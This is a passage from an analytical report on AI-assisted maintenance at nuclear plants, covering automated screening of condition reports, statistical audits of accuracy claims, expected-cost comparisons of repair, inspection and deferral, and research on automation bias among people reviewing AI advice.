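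The utilities EPRI surveyed had automated screening to very different degrees. One used its software only for advice for nearly two years before any report skipped the committee. It then fully automated the screening of about 20% of its reports, and it reported no errors in their severity ratings. Another ended its pilot with 79% accuracy on priority, which was too low to automate. At a third utility's plant, the software got priority right 97% of the time, but got both priority and severity right only 80% of the time. The plant replaced the committee meeting with the software, and staff reviewed the results by exception. By December 2024, slides from Idaho National Laboratory (2024) described AI as already automating the screening committee's work.

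Automation leaves people the harder reports, so EPRI expects a committee to get through fewer per hour. The plant must also keep people who can judge these reports. Once people stop deciding the easy cases, those cases no longer provide new training examples. If developers retrain the models on the software's own answers, the models become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### The 38,000 reports

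*Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by the investor SJF Ventures, describes "one case" in which Nuclearn's condition report sorter and its Maintenance Rule tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports. It credits them with saving over 5,600 hours of engineering time at 99.95% accuracy. SJF has a financial interest in Nuclearn, and its claim combines two products that make different decisions.

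Since 87% of 38,000 is about 33,000 reports, the saving was roughly ten minutes per report. That seems closer to one engineer's yes-or-no check than to a full committee review, and much of the automation may have been Maintenance Rule decisions. Fox's *Automating 50.59s with AI* lists determining functional failure status among the tasks Nuclearn's software performs.

If the 99.95% applies to each automated report, about 17 of the 33,000 were wrong, and it matters a great deal whether those were missed functional failures. If there had been only 17 functional failures among the 33,000, software that answered "no" every time would have scored 99.95% while missing all 17.

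It is also unclear what correct answers the software could have been measured against. EPRI puts the human error rate for highly important fields at 1% to 2%, based on experience rather than formal measurement, which is 20 to 40 times the rate claimed for the software. Comparing the software with routine human decisions couldn't establish such a low rate unless someone carefully re-examined each disagreement, and even that would miss any mistakes they shared.

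### What an audit can prove

Suppose the plant picks 300 of the 33,000 automated reports at random, checks them carefully and finds no error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the audit can't rule out an error rate near 1%, or about 330 wrong reports. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same upper limit. To support a claim of 99.95% accuracy, the plant would need to check about 6,000 reports and find no errors.

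EPRI recommends sampling 5% to 10% of automated reports in the long run. For 33,000 reports, that means 1,650 to 3,300 checks. If the checks found no errors, up to about 60 errors could remain with the smaller sample, or about 30 with the larger one. Sampled reports should go through the normal screening process unmarked, so that reviewers don't know they are checking the software.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare, serious mistakes. If the software had wrongly marked 33 serious defects as minor, a random sample of 300 reports would miss all of them about 74% of the time. A plant can improve its chances of finding them by taking extra samples from reports about safety-related equipment, where such mistakes would do the most harm.

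In 2022, EPRI found no specific quality control methods in any of the systems it surveyed. Most plants relied on human review of almost every output, which was a reasonable safeguard at the time but weakens as more reports are processed without committee review.

### Screening inspection data

Inspectors check welds and other metal parts for cracks by sending ultrasound into the metal and studying the echoes. Analysts may need days to read the results, often during an outage. In one case, AI cut a four-day review to about four hours, according to EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Reduce Primary Component NDE Inspection* (NDE is non-destructive examination, which means testing a part without damaging it).

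Savings on that scale are hard to achieve if analysts still read everything. If they look only at the areas the software flags, nobody examines the cracks it misses. The software may still detect a failing pump bearing later, because the bearing keeps getting hotter, but a missed crack may stay hidden until the next inspection, at least one outage later.

This makes testing before use especially important. EPRI Journal (2025) reports that analysts at Constellation Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority tried EPRI's tool separately from their formal inspections, so a miss in the trial could not affect the official result. The tool was then used at two units of Vattenfall's Ringhals plant in Sweden in 2025. Sweden approves inspection methods in two formal steps, the first using practice pieces that inspectors may study in advance.

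Testing the software on practice pieces has the same statistical limit as an audit. Suppose it finds all 30 cracks in a set of pieces. It could still miss nearly 10% of such cracks. Real cracks may also be harder to detect than those in the practice pieces.

### Paperwork as safety work

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise plans to have language models write nuclear licensing documents. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between designs and explain why the plant is safe. Drafting the documents faster doesn't achieve this if nobody has done the reasoning, and a tiny mistake in them could have catastrophic consequences.

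Guerra and Khlaaf write about licensing, but part of their argument also applies to condition reports. A committee that discusses the warm bearing may remember a similar problem on another pump or realise that two departments are describing the same fault. Software could label the report correctly without anyone at the plant making either connection.

People who build and support these tools see the work differently. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Vincent said that most of what he and Fox did in their years at nuclear plants "wasn't technical, it was matching patterns". He recalled reviewers returning the same procedure five times because a citation was one character off. Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that AI could help regulators and builders find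 gaps in a safety analysis during licensing, while people did the final validation.

Vincent's description fits citations and office chairs better than it fits serious defects. In the EPRI study, he and Fox wrote that judging severity requires understanding the equipment, the state of the plant and many interrelated factors, and that it usually takes more discussion than any other field. Their account of that decision supports Guerra and Khlaaf.

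The strongest argument for sorting software is that it could give people more time for those discussions. EPRI says some plants will spend the time they save on their most serious reports instead of cutting the total effort. At those plants, automation could lead to more of the reasoning that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect, but plants that cut the committee's hours wouldn't get that benefit.

Nuclearn is also considering uses beyond sorting. Fox asks in his slides whether software could fully automate 50.59 evaluations, which plants use to decide whether they may make a change without the NRC's prior approval. Engineers doing these evaluations must work out how the change could affect the plant's safety, so Guerra and Khlaaf's objection applies much more directly here than to routing a report about a broken chair.

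## Choosing between repair now, inspection and deferral

Once the alert about the warm bearing reaches the system engineer, the engineer has to recommend repairing the pump now, inspecting it first, or deferring the work until the refuelling outage. The engineer can compare these options by expected cost, multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

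### The expected cost of each option

*Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) adds the expected costs of inspections, repairs and failures over the years a structure is in use. For one decision about one pump, the sums are short. If p is the chance that the fault is real and q is the chance that a real fault makes the pump fail before the outage, then:

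Repair now = cost of repair

Inspect first = cost of inspection + p × cost of repair

Defer = p × q × cost of failure

These formulas assume that inspections are always right, repairs always work and sound pumps don't fail. The figures in the table are invented. The chance of a real fault is 15.4%, the result Bayes' rule gave for an alert at the middle threshold. A real fault has a 30% chance of causing a failure before the outage. A failure costs $2 million, a repair $150,000 and an inspection $20,000.

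| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair now | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Inspect, then repair if needed | $20,000 + 0.154 × $150,000 | about $43,000 |
| Defer | 0.154 × 0.30 × $2,000,000 | about $92,000 |

Inspection is clearly the cheapest option. The figure for deferral is slightly too low because it omits the repair a faulty pump will still need if it survives until the outage. Including that repair adds about $16,000 and doesn't change the ranking. The figures are averages over many alerts. For any one pump, deferral has about a 5% chance of ending in a $2 million failure and otherwise costs little or nothing.

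Suppose the screen shows "bearing wear, 90%" and the engineer takes that as the chance of a fault. The engineer's estimate of the expected cost rises to $540,000 for deferral and $155,000 for inspection, so immediate repair at $150,000 looks like the best choice, even though the pump's condition hasn't changed. If the utility made this mistake with all 585 alerts at that threshold, it would repair 495 sound pumps at a cost of about $74 million.

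Real displays can lead engineers to make the same mistake. In three of the four Salem cases, Walker and colleagues' random forest gave a confidence of 100%. An engineer who took that figure at face value would see no reason to inspect.

### What an inspection is worth

The value of an inspection is the expected cost of the best choice without it minus the expected cost with it, excluding the cost of the inspection. In the pump example, that is $92,000 minus $23,000, or about $69,000. Since the inspection costs $20,000, it leaves the plant about $49,000 better off on average. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, point out that an inspection has no value if no result would change what the plant does next. An oil sample adds nothing to the decision about a bearing if the engineer will replace the bearing whatever the sample shows, or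 if the result will arrive too late to act on.

The formulas also show when inspection is the cheapest option:

cost of inspection / (q × cost of failure − cost of repair) < p < 1 − cost of inspection / cost of repair

With the invented figures, inspection is the right choice when p, the chance of a fault, is between about 4% and 87%, so the engineer doesn't need a precise estimate of p. Inspection is right at both 15% and 50%, for example. The misread 90% was just above this range.

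If an inspection costs more than a new part, it is always cheaper to replace the part, according to *A Polynomial Algorithm for Computing the Optimal Repair Strategy* (2013). An inspection may cost more than a small sensor, but it is very unlikely to cost more than a pump motor.

An inspection can be worthwhile even when a fault is almost certain, if the engineer doesn't know which fault it is. When the models at Salem were split between a diffuser fault and waterbox fouling, Walker and colleagues expected that the engineer would still want to investigate. Cleaning a waterbox and dismantling a pump are different jobs, so the inspection's result could change the work order.

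Real inspections miss faults and raise false alarms. If this one finds 90% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound pumps, the expected cost of inspecting first rises from $43,000 to about $56,000, still well below the cost of deferral. If it found only half the faults, the expected cost would be about $84,000, and the advantage would nearly disappear. Bismut and Straub cite several studies in which inspection methods performed differently in the field than in trials, so a detection rate measured on a vendor's test pieces may be too high.

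A clean result from the 90% inspection would leave about a 1.9% chance that the pump is faulty, if the inspection's errors are independent of the software's. That is reassuring, but still nearly twice the 1% chance for an average pump before any alert.

The value of an inspection also depends on the reading at which the inspector reports a defect. Bismut and Straub give an invented example in which failure costs 800 times as much as repair. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.94 times the cost of a repair, and a measurement with the best reporting threshold cuts that to 0.65. A threshold chosen without considering the costs cuts it only to 0.70, which loses about a sixth of the measurement's value.

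### Faults that maintenance introduces

Bismut and Straub's rule for repair allows for the chance that the equipment fails anyway. It favours repair over doing nothing only if:

cost of failure × P(failure without repair) > cost of repair + cost of failure × P(failure after repair)

Repairing now carries its own risk, partly because mechanics sometimes introduce faults while they work. Ballesteros (2016), in *Events Related to Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 921 events from 2002 to 2013 in which maintenance was a direct or root cause, drawn from French, German, US and international databases. Maintenance-related events make up around 30% of those in a typical database. Periodic maintenance accounted for 47% of the events studied, and the most common root cause, at 27%, was work done incorrectly.

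These percentages don't give the risk of a single job. Plants do a great deal of periodic maintenance, so it would account for many events even if each job were very safe. A Finnish study, *Systematic Analysis and Prevention of Human Originated Common Cause Failures* (Laakso, 2006), has the same limitation but gives a better idea of what goes wrong. It examined 4,400 fault repair orders from three years at the Olkiluoto plant and identified 334 cases of human error. Dividing one number by the other gives nearly 8%, but the orders cover only faults that needed repair. Finding the chance that a job introduces a fault would require dividing by all maintenance jobs, including those that went well.

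Some of the errors would have misled monitoring software. At Finland's other plant, Loviisa, staff found in September 1995 that two temperature measurements were reading too high because someone had cross-connected them during a repair in April 1993. A model trained on data from that period would have treated the wrong readings as normal. At both plants, more of the errors involved instrumentation and electrical equipment than other equipment, though Laakso attributes this partly to the large number of instruments that plants maintain.

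Suppose that 2% of pump repairs leave behind a fault that causes a failure before the outage. The expected cost of repairing now then rises by $40,000 to $190,000, and the expected cost of inspecting first rises to about $49,000. If 5% of repairs did this, immediate repair would make the pump more likely to fail than leaving it alone, since the chance of failure without repair is only 4.6%. The method of inspection also matters, because a technician who measures vibration from outside the casing is much less likely to damage the pump than one who opens it.

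### Radiation dose, lost redundancy and shared faults

Circulating water pumps handle river water, so work on them normally involves little or no radiation, but work close to the reactor coolant system exposes mechanics whether or not the fault is real. US rules require plants to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, which makes a needless repair hard to justify. Deferring a job until an outage can expose workers to much less radiation, because some of the most intense radiation near the coolant pipes fades within minutes of shutdown.

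A pump under repair is also unavailable. If two auxiliary feedwater pumps can each supply the required flow, taking one out of service for three days leaves the plant dependent on the other, a risk that the repair bill doesn't include.

The formulas also treat each pump separately, although identical pumps can share a fault, such as bearings from the same bad batch or a setup mistake by the same crew. Suppose each of two pumps has a 5% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one failure in ten is a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause disables both pumps, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.7%. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues describe common-cause failures as so rare that regulators have to combine operating experience from several countries to understand them.

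This makes inspection more valuable than the single-pump calculation suggests, because a worn bearing in one pump is a reason to check the others. It also makes repairing several pumps at once risky. During an outage at Loviisa in September 1996, workers installed new motor-operated valves and tested their settings only while the system was cold. Four of them leaked in October, when the reactor was at power and the system was hot. At both Finnish plants, more than half of the repeated errors made during outages were still undetected when the reactor returned to power. A plant that repairs one pump and runs it for a while before opening the next may discover such a mistake while it affects only one pump.

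### Why deferral needs stronger evidence than extra work

If the only options are repair and deferral, deferral is cheaper when the chance of failure before the outage is below $150,000 / $2 million, or 7.5%. An engineer should therefore be at least 92.5% sure that the pump will last before deferring. If a failure cost $15 million, the engineer would need to be 99% sure. Estimates of remaining useful life are rarely precise enough to support that much certainty on their own.

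An unnecessary repair is also easier to discover than a bad deferral. When mechanics open a pump and find nothing wrong, the as-found record shows that the work wasn't needed. A bad deferral may leave no trace until the pump fails, and if the pump survives, the decision looks correct. The saving from deferral comes immediately, often to the manager who made the decision, while the failure may come years later. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the owner put off a shutdown for inspection and later found deep corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel.

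Rules on maintenance intervals further protect equipment that matters to safety. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant's maintenance intervals to follow from its safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe to operate. *LC 28*, ONR's guide for inspectors, treats failure to do scheduled work within its interval as non-compliance. Extending an interval requires a justification and sometimes ONR's agreement. A prediction that the equipment is healthy could be part of the justification, but the guide also calls for operating experience and engineering evidence.

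The argument against this caution is that extra work isn't always safer. According to Bismut and Straub, some early researchers ignored false alarms in inspections because they assumed that unnecessary repairs could only improve reliability. Nuclear standards are still based on the assumption that plants will repair any defect they detect, and that needless repairs are negligible compared with plant safety. Nuclear Engineering International's *The birth of value-based maintenance* blames a "more is better" culture for unsustainable costs. The Finnish errors are a more serious objection because they show that maintenance can make equipment less reliable. Laakso recommends using more condition data to avoid preventive work that might cause failures.

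This objection is strongest for intrusive work on a machine with no sign of a fault, and much weaker once a second instrument has confirmed the alert. In the earlier example, a second independent check raised the chance of a fault to 77%, which would mean a 23% chance of failure before the outage. Leaving that pump alone would be safer only if repair errors were extremely common.

### What a sound deferral contains

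A sound deferral starts with a written reason that someone could later prove wrong, such as "The bearing is 8 °C above normal, a portable thermometer confirms the reading, the oil sample is clean and vibration hasn't changed." The next engineer can check each of those claims, whereas "The model shows low risk" is too vague to check.

A deferral needs an expiry date, normally the outage or work slot in which the job will be done. If the outage moves, the deferral should lapse unless someone reviews the evidence again. Two extra weeks can change the chance of failure considerably, and planners who carry the job over to the new date have deferred it again without examining that decision.

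Until then, someone has to monitor the pump. Under ONR's guide, a plant should be clear about which measurements it monitors, what values are acceptable and whether the monitoring covers every way the equipment could fail. For instance, bearing temperature alone may not reveal a cracked shaft. At least one measurement should be independent of the sensor that raised the alert, and a named person should be responsible for checking it.

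Finally, the deferral should state the reading at which it ends. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) uses a similar rule, which calls for repair whenever a measured defect exceeds a set size. According to the paper, basing repairs on observations very likely costs less over a structure's life than repairing at fixed times regardless of condition. The limit has to leave time to act. In the running example, operators must stop the pump at 90 °C, and the bearing is at 68 °C and warming by about 0.4 °C a day. If planners need ten days to arrange the repair, the bearing could warm by another 4 °C in that time, or 8 °C if the rate doubles, so the deferral should end at about 82 °C.

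At the current rate, the bearing would reach 82 °C in about five weeks, before the outage, which is 45 days away. The deferral will probably end early, so planners should order the bearing now.

Deferrals that are reasonable one at a time can add up to a dangerous backlog. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has found individual North Sea oil and gas installations with thousands of hours of safety-critical work outstanding, according to The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare ‘alarming’ safety failings in North Sea*. On floating production vessels, HSE (2025) found that overdue inspections of hulls and moorings were hard to see within the overall maintenance backlog. Before approving another deferral, a manager should know what other work is outstanding on the same system.

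### Safety limits and plant risk models

For safety-related equipment, the best option under the expected-cost rule may be one the plant isn't allowed to take. Suppose an auxiliary feedwater pump has a 72-hour repair limit, but the repair will take five days. Running for the extra two days would earn $2 million. If the chance of a serious accident in that time is one in a million and an accident would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is only $100,000. Running has the lower expected cost, but operators must begin shutting the reactor down when the 72 hours run out.

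There are good reasons for the limit to take priority. The one-in-a-million figure comes from models of events too rare to check against experience, and if the true figure were more than 20 times higher, the calculation would favour the opposite choice. The owner would collect the $2 million, while people living near the plant would bear much of the harm. The licence also settles in advance how much risk is acceptable, which is better than deciding it when the repair is already running late.

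Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the safety case to specify the minimum equipment that must stay available during maintenance. ONR's *Examination, Inspection, Maintenance and Testing of items important to Safety* (2023) adds that changes to equipment or its maintenance shouldn't reduce the level of safety set in the safety case. Within these limits, a plant can choose the cheapest option.

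Plant risk models inform both the limits and the choices made within them. A probabilistic safety assessment, called a probabilistic risk assessment in the United States, lists the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage the reactor core and estimates how often each might occur. To assess a repair, analysts mark the pump as unavailable and recalculate the risk. They then multiply the increase in core damage frequency by the time the pump is out to get the added risk of the repair. The Maintenance Rule requires US plants to assess and manage the increase in risk before they do such work.

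The same model applies to the choice between repair and deferral. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a repair takes the auxiliary feedwater pump out of service for three days, and that the unrepaired pump has a 4.6% chance of failing when needed. Each day of waiting then adds 4.6% as much risk as a day with the pump out of service, so a three-day repair adds as much risk as about 65 days of waiting (3 / 0.046). If the outage is 45 days away, waiting is safer, provided that the pump still passes its operability determination and won't be needed while mechanics repair it during the outage. If the outage is a year away, repairing now is safer. The comparison leaves out maintenance errors, which would favour waiting, and common-cause faults, which could favour an early inspection of both pumps.

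Condition data can also support longer intervals between routine tests. A 2023 Oak Ridge study, listed in *Plant Modernization* by the US Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, proposes using the self-diagnostics of digital control equipment to help justify such extensions. The proposal uses risk-informed guidance that the NRC has already approved, so a plant would still have to make a formal case for the change.

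Misreading an alert makes the risk model's result wrong too. If an analyst entered the displayed 90% as the chance of a fault, the calculated chance that the feedwater pump wouldn't work would become 27%, and the break-even time would fall from 65 days to 11. The plant would then take a probably sound safety pump out of service 45 days before an outage, believing this was the safer choice.

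## How reviewers come to trust AI advice too much or too little

An engineer who takes "bearing wear, 90%" at face value may not know that the figure is poorly calibrated. But people also follow automated advice when they know it can be wrong and can see evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on automated advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Most experiments on it come from aviation and medicine.

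Automation bias can produce an error of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. For example, a system engineer might order a new bearing because the software attributes a temperature rise to bearing wear, without opening the oil report, which indicates a blocked cooler. Automation bias can also produce an error of omission, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, a thermometer stuck at 60 °C might trigger no alert, so nobody checks the vibration data, which show a month-long rise.

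People monitor a system less closely once it has worked well for a while, and this complacency often comes before an error of omission. An engineer who used to check every pump's trends on Monday mornings may stop after a year in which the software caught every problem first, which does no harm until the software misses one.

The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. False alarms encourage it. At the middle threshold in the earlier invented example, an engineer who dismissed every alert would be right 85% of the time, but would also ignore all 90 faults the software had caught. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a military case. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner,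 but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### The cockpit experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight short simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always correct and warned them that the aid could be wrong.

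The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 38 when it missed an event. Leaving out its wrong instructions, these figures imply that the aid would have had to miss about a quarter of all events before students did better without it. A plant can't rely on this kind of average, because one missed pump failure may do more harm than handling dozens of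 minor alerts well would prevent.

Professional pilots made the same errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. During one simulated flight, a message falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they also said they wouldn't do so because of such a message alone.

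Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that the pilots said this before the flight, whereas Aviation Today places it in a questionnaire afterwards. If Aviation Today is right, the pilots were describing a standard they had just failed to apply, perhaps without noticing, rather than breaking a resolution. On either account, asking engineers how they treat alerts is a poor way to find out what they do.

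When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, some also "remembered" cues that had never appeared. This is a problem for any plant that relies on explanations written afterward. An engineer could sincerely record that vibration was high at the time of a decision when it wasn't, and only the stored sensor data would reveal the error.

Skitka then investigated why people follow wrong instructions from a computer. They might fail to look at the gauges, or they might look but trust the computer more. She took one scenario from a 1992 flight simulation in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. Seventy students read that the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to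 +1 (always follow the computer), their average answer was 0.01. The students chose the more reliable source. Another 69 students gave similar answers to a scenario about a car.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the other evidence. If that holds in plants, an oil report that nobody opens is more dangerous than one an engineer reads and dismisses. The written scenarios were easy, though, because they gave exact reliability figures for both sources, which a monitoring engineer seldom has.

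In a third scenario, 61 students imagined that they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant and that the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, or the other way round. They showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, even if it was the less reliable one. This tendency was stronger when they were told that waiting could release radioactivity. In maintenance, it would lead people to open machines they should leave alone, risking repair errors like those at the Finnish plants. But real staff, unlike the students, have outage schedules to protect and lost output to explain to a manager, and both push them towards waiting.

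### Accountability and a second pair of eyes

Plants usually guard against careless decisions by holding a named person accountable and having someone else check the decision. The cockpit research gives limited support for accountability and less for the second check.

In the 1998 pilot experiment, making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots.

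It isn't clear that feeling accountable made the pilots check more. Mosier and colleagues found the link only when they went back over the data, and careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. Stein cites a later experiment, published in 2000, as evidence that a personal sense of accountability reduces both omission and commission errors, while merely complying with a procedure doesn't give the same protection. Similarly, among Skitka's 80 students, those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors. A signature on a work order imposes accountability from outside, so this evidence suggests that a plant shouldn't assume the signature alone will make an engineer open the oil report.

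To test whether a second person helps, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors). The pairs did no better than the students flying alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in their published account of the crew research. They also found that training people about these errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

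The student co-pilots in the crew experiment had to work through 75 multiplication problems while helping to monitor the flight. A work planner or shift manager also has other things to do when an AI-supported diagnosis arrives for approval. More importantly, both students in a crew were looking at the same screen. A second reviewer at a plant who sees only the model's diagnosis is in much the same position as the co-pilot. But a system engineer who takes a vibration reading at the pump adds new evidence, and the experiment didn't test that kind of check.

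### Recent experiments with AI advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In one experiment it cites, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, extracted greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. The screen showed a value "according to the AI", which they could correct. The researchers had surveyed their attitudes to AI a week earlier and presented that survey as unrelated.

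Participants were less likely to correct a wrong value if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Plant staff face a similar difference in effort when agreeing with an alert takes one click but disagreeing takes a written justification or a walk to the pump house with a portable thermometer. However, the participants were online workers with little at stake, and probably few of them knew much about emissions reporting.

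A smaller experiment comes closer to expert work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then at least two weeks later saw the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half the images.

The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38, about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong answer. Average performance still improved, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming correct. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, and those who felt more confident while using it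 relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision may therefore be a poor sign that the decision is right.

The experts were also anchored by the AI's estimate, meaning that it pulled their answers towards it whether it was right or wrong. It counted for nearly as much in their final answers as their own first estimates did. Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice:

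weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The same effect can influence estimates of remaining useful life. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer thinks the warm bearing will last 30 days, then sees the model's estimate of 60 and settles on 45. The weight of advice is 15 / 30, or 0.5. The outage is 45 days away, so an engineer who would have repaired the pump beforehand may now think the repair can wait. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway generally makes sense if the advice is well founded and independent of the first estimate. The advice isn't independent if the engineer and the model both relied on the same faulty thermometer.

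Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2% when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and AI background.

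The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the advice came from an extensively tested source and 4.6% when the source was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI may explain the cadets' results, but don't claim to have shown it. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public answered in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

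Their figures for under-reliance need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. But the design should have produced about 520 easier trials with AI advice among the cadets, close to the 516 they count, so their total seems to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI. If it does, a cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice, and the true rate of under-reliance would be much lower.

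Neither the pathologists nor the cadets could make an error of omission, because the AI gave advice on every case it was used for. Monitoring software in a plant raises no alert about most pumps most of the time. The best figures here on the mistakes people can make when software gives no alert still come from 1990s studies of students using joysticks.

### Do plant engineers behave like this?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives the strongest reason for doubt. It covers 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Nine found automation bias and four didn't, though the breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the count may be off by one. The bias was much weaker among experts doing their own real tasks. Many of the other studies gave people an unfamiliar problem in a laboratory, where relying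 on the computer may be sensible.

We can infer little about the size of the effect from a count of nine against four, because the studies differed in their tasks and in how they measured bias. Ziadeh and Knoche complain that studies with similar designs reached opposite results, even on whether experts show the bias at all. Their finding about real tasks is still plausible, and it fits what Rosbach and colleagues found about experience. Experts often know what the raw data should look like and can reach a decision without the AI.

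Expertise doesn't remove the bias. The pathologists abandoned some correct answers after receiving wrong advice, even though they were trained to make that kind of judgement. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an analysis of several medical studies, which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. According to Stein, a trial found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

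None of these experiments tested engineers or maintenance staff at a nuclear plant. Skitka's reactor scenario is the closest in subject, but students played the shift supervisors. Stein, who looked at the nuclear field specifically, says direct evidence on regulatory review is limited because AI is still new there. Any percentage given for how often system engineers follow bad advice therefore comes from studies of other professions.

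Some features of plant work should help reviewers judge AI advice. A system engineer usually has days to decide and can order a measurement that doesn't depend on the model. Many engineers also know their pumps well. If staff respond to advice by inspecting the equipment, as they did in Crook and Nedrow's case of the tripped oil pump, they will catch many errors of commission.

Other features make the bias more likely. A monitoring centre may cover several units, so its engineers can't know every machine as well as the system engineer does. Checking a reading may mean sending someone across the site. Engineers also have the least experience with the rarest faults. An engineer at Salem could work for years without seeing a diffuser fault. When a model flags or misses such a fault, the engineer may have little knowledge with which to check its output.

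When a fault is familiar, plant engineers will probably follow bad advice less often than Skitka's students did. There is much less reason to expect them to do better than the students on rare faults or on pumps that the software never flags.

### The risks of slow review

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that having more time doesn't solve the problem. His paper deals with regulators and risk analysts who use AI to summarise documents, check them against requirements or flag anomalies. Their reviews can last months, and licensing can take years. Stein accepts that working at this pace has advantages over working in a cockpit. Reviewers are under less pressure to decide quickly, several people can catch a mistake, and having to write down their reasons forces them to engage with the evidence, unless they just copy the AI's reasons.

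Stein thinks slow work also has risks. Reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right, and after months or years they may treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. When documents are long and technical, reviewers are tempted to rely on the tool instead of reading them. Staff who no longer do routine checks lose the skill to recognise when the tool has failed. Where several people share a review, each may assume that someone else has checked the AI's output. Stein thinks the worst failures of a tool with 95% accuracy may come only after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

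He is open about how much of this he infers. He calls the paper anticipatory, meaning that it tries to identify failures before they become routine. For habituation and loss of skill, he relies mainly on reviews of research in aviation, medicine and other automated work, and extends their findings to periods of months and years. His evidence on shared responsibility comes from the work on two-person crews, in which pairs of students spent only minutes on a task. That experiment shows that a second person can fail to help, but not why. The co-pilots may have been busy with their sums rather than assuming that the pilot had checked.

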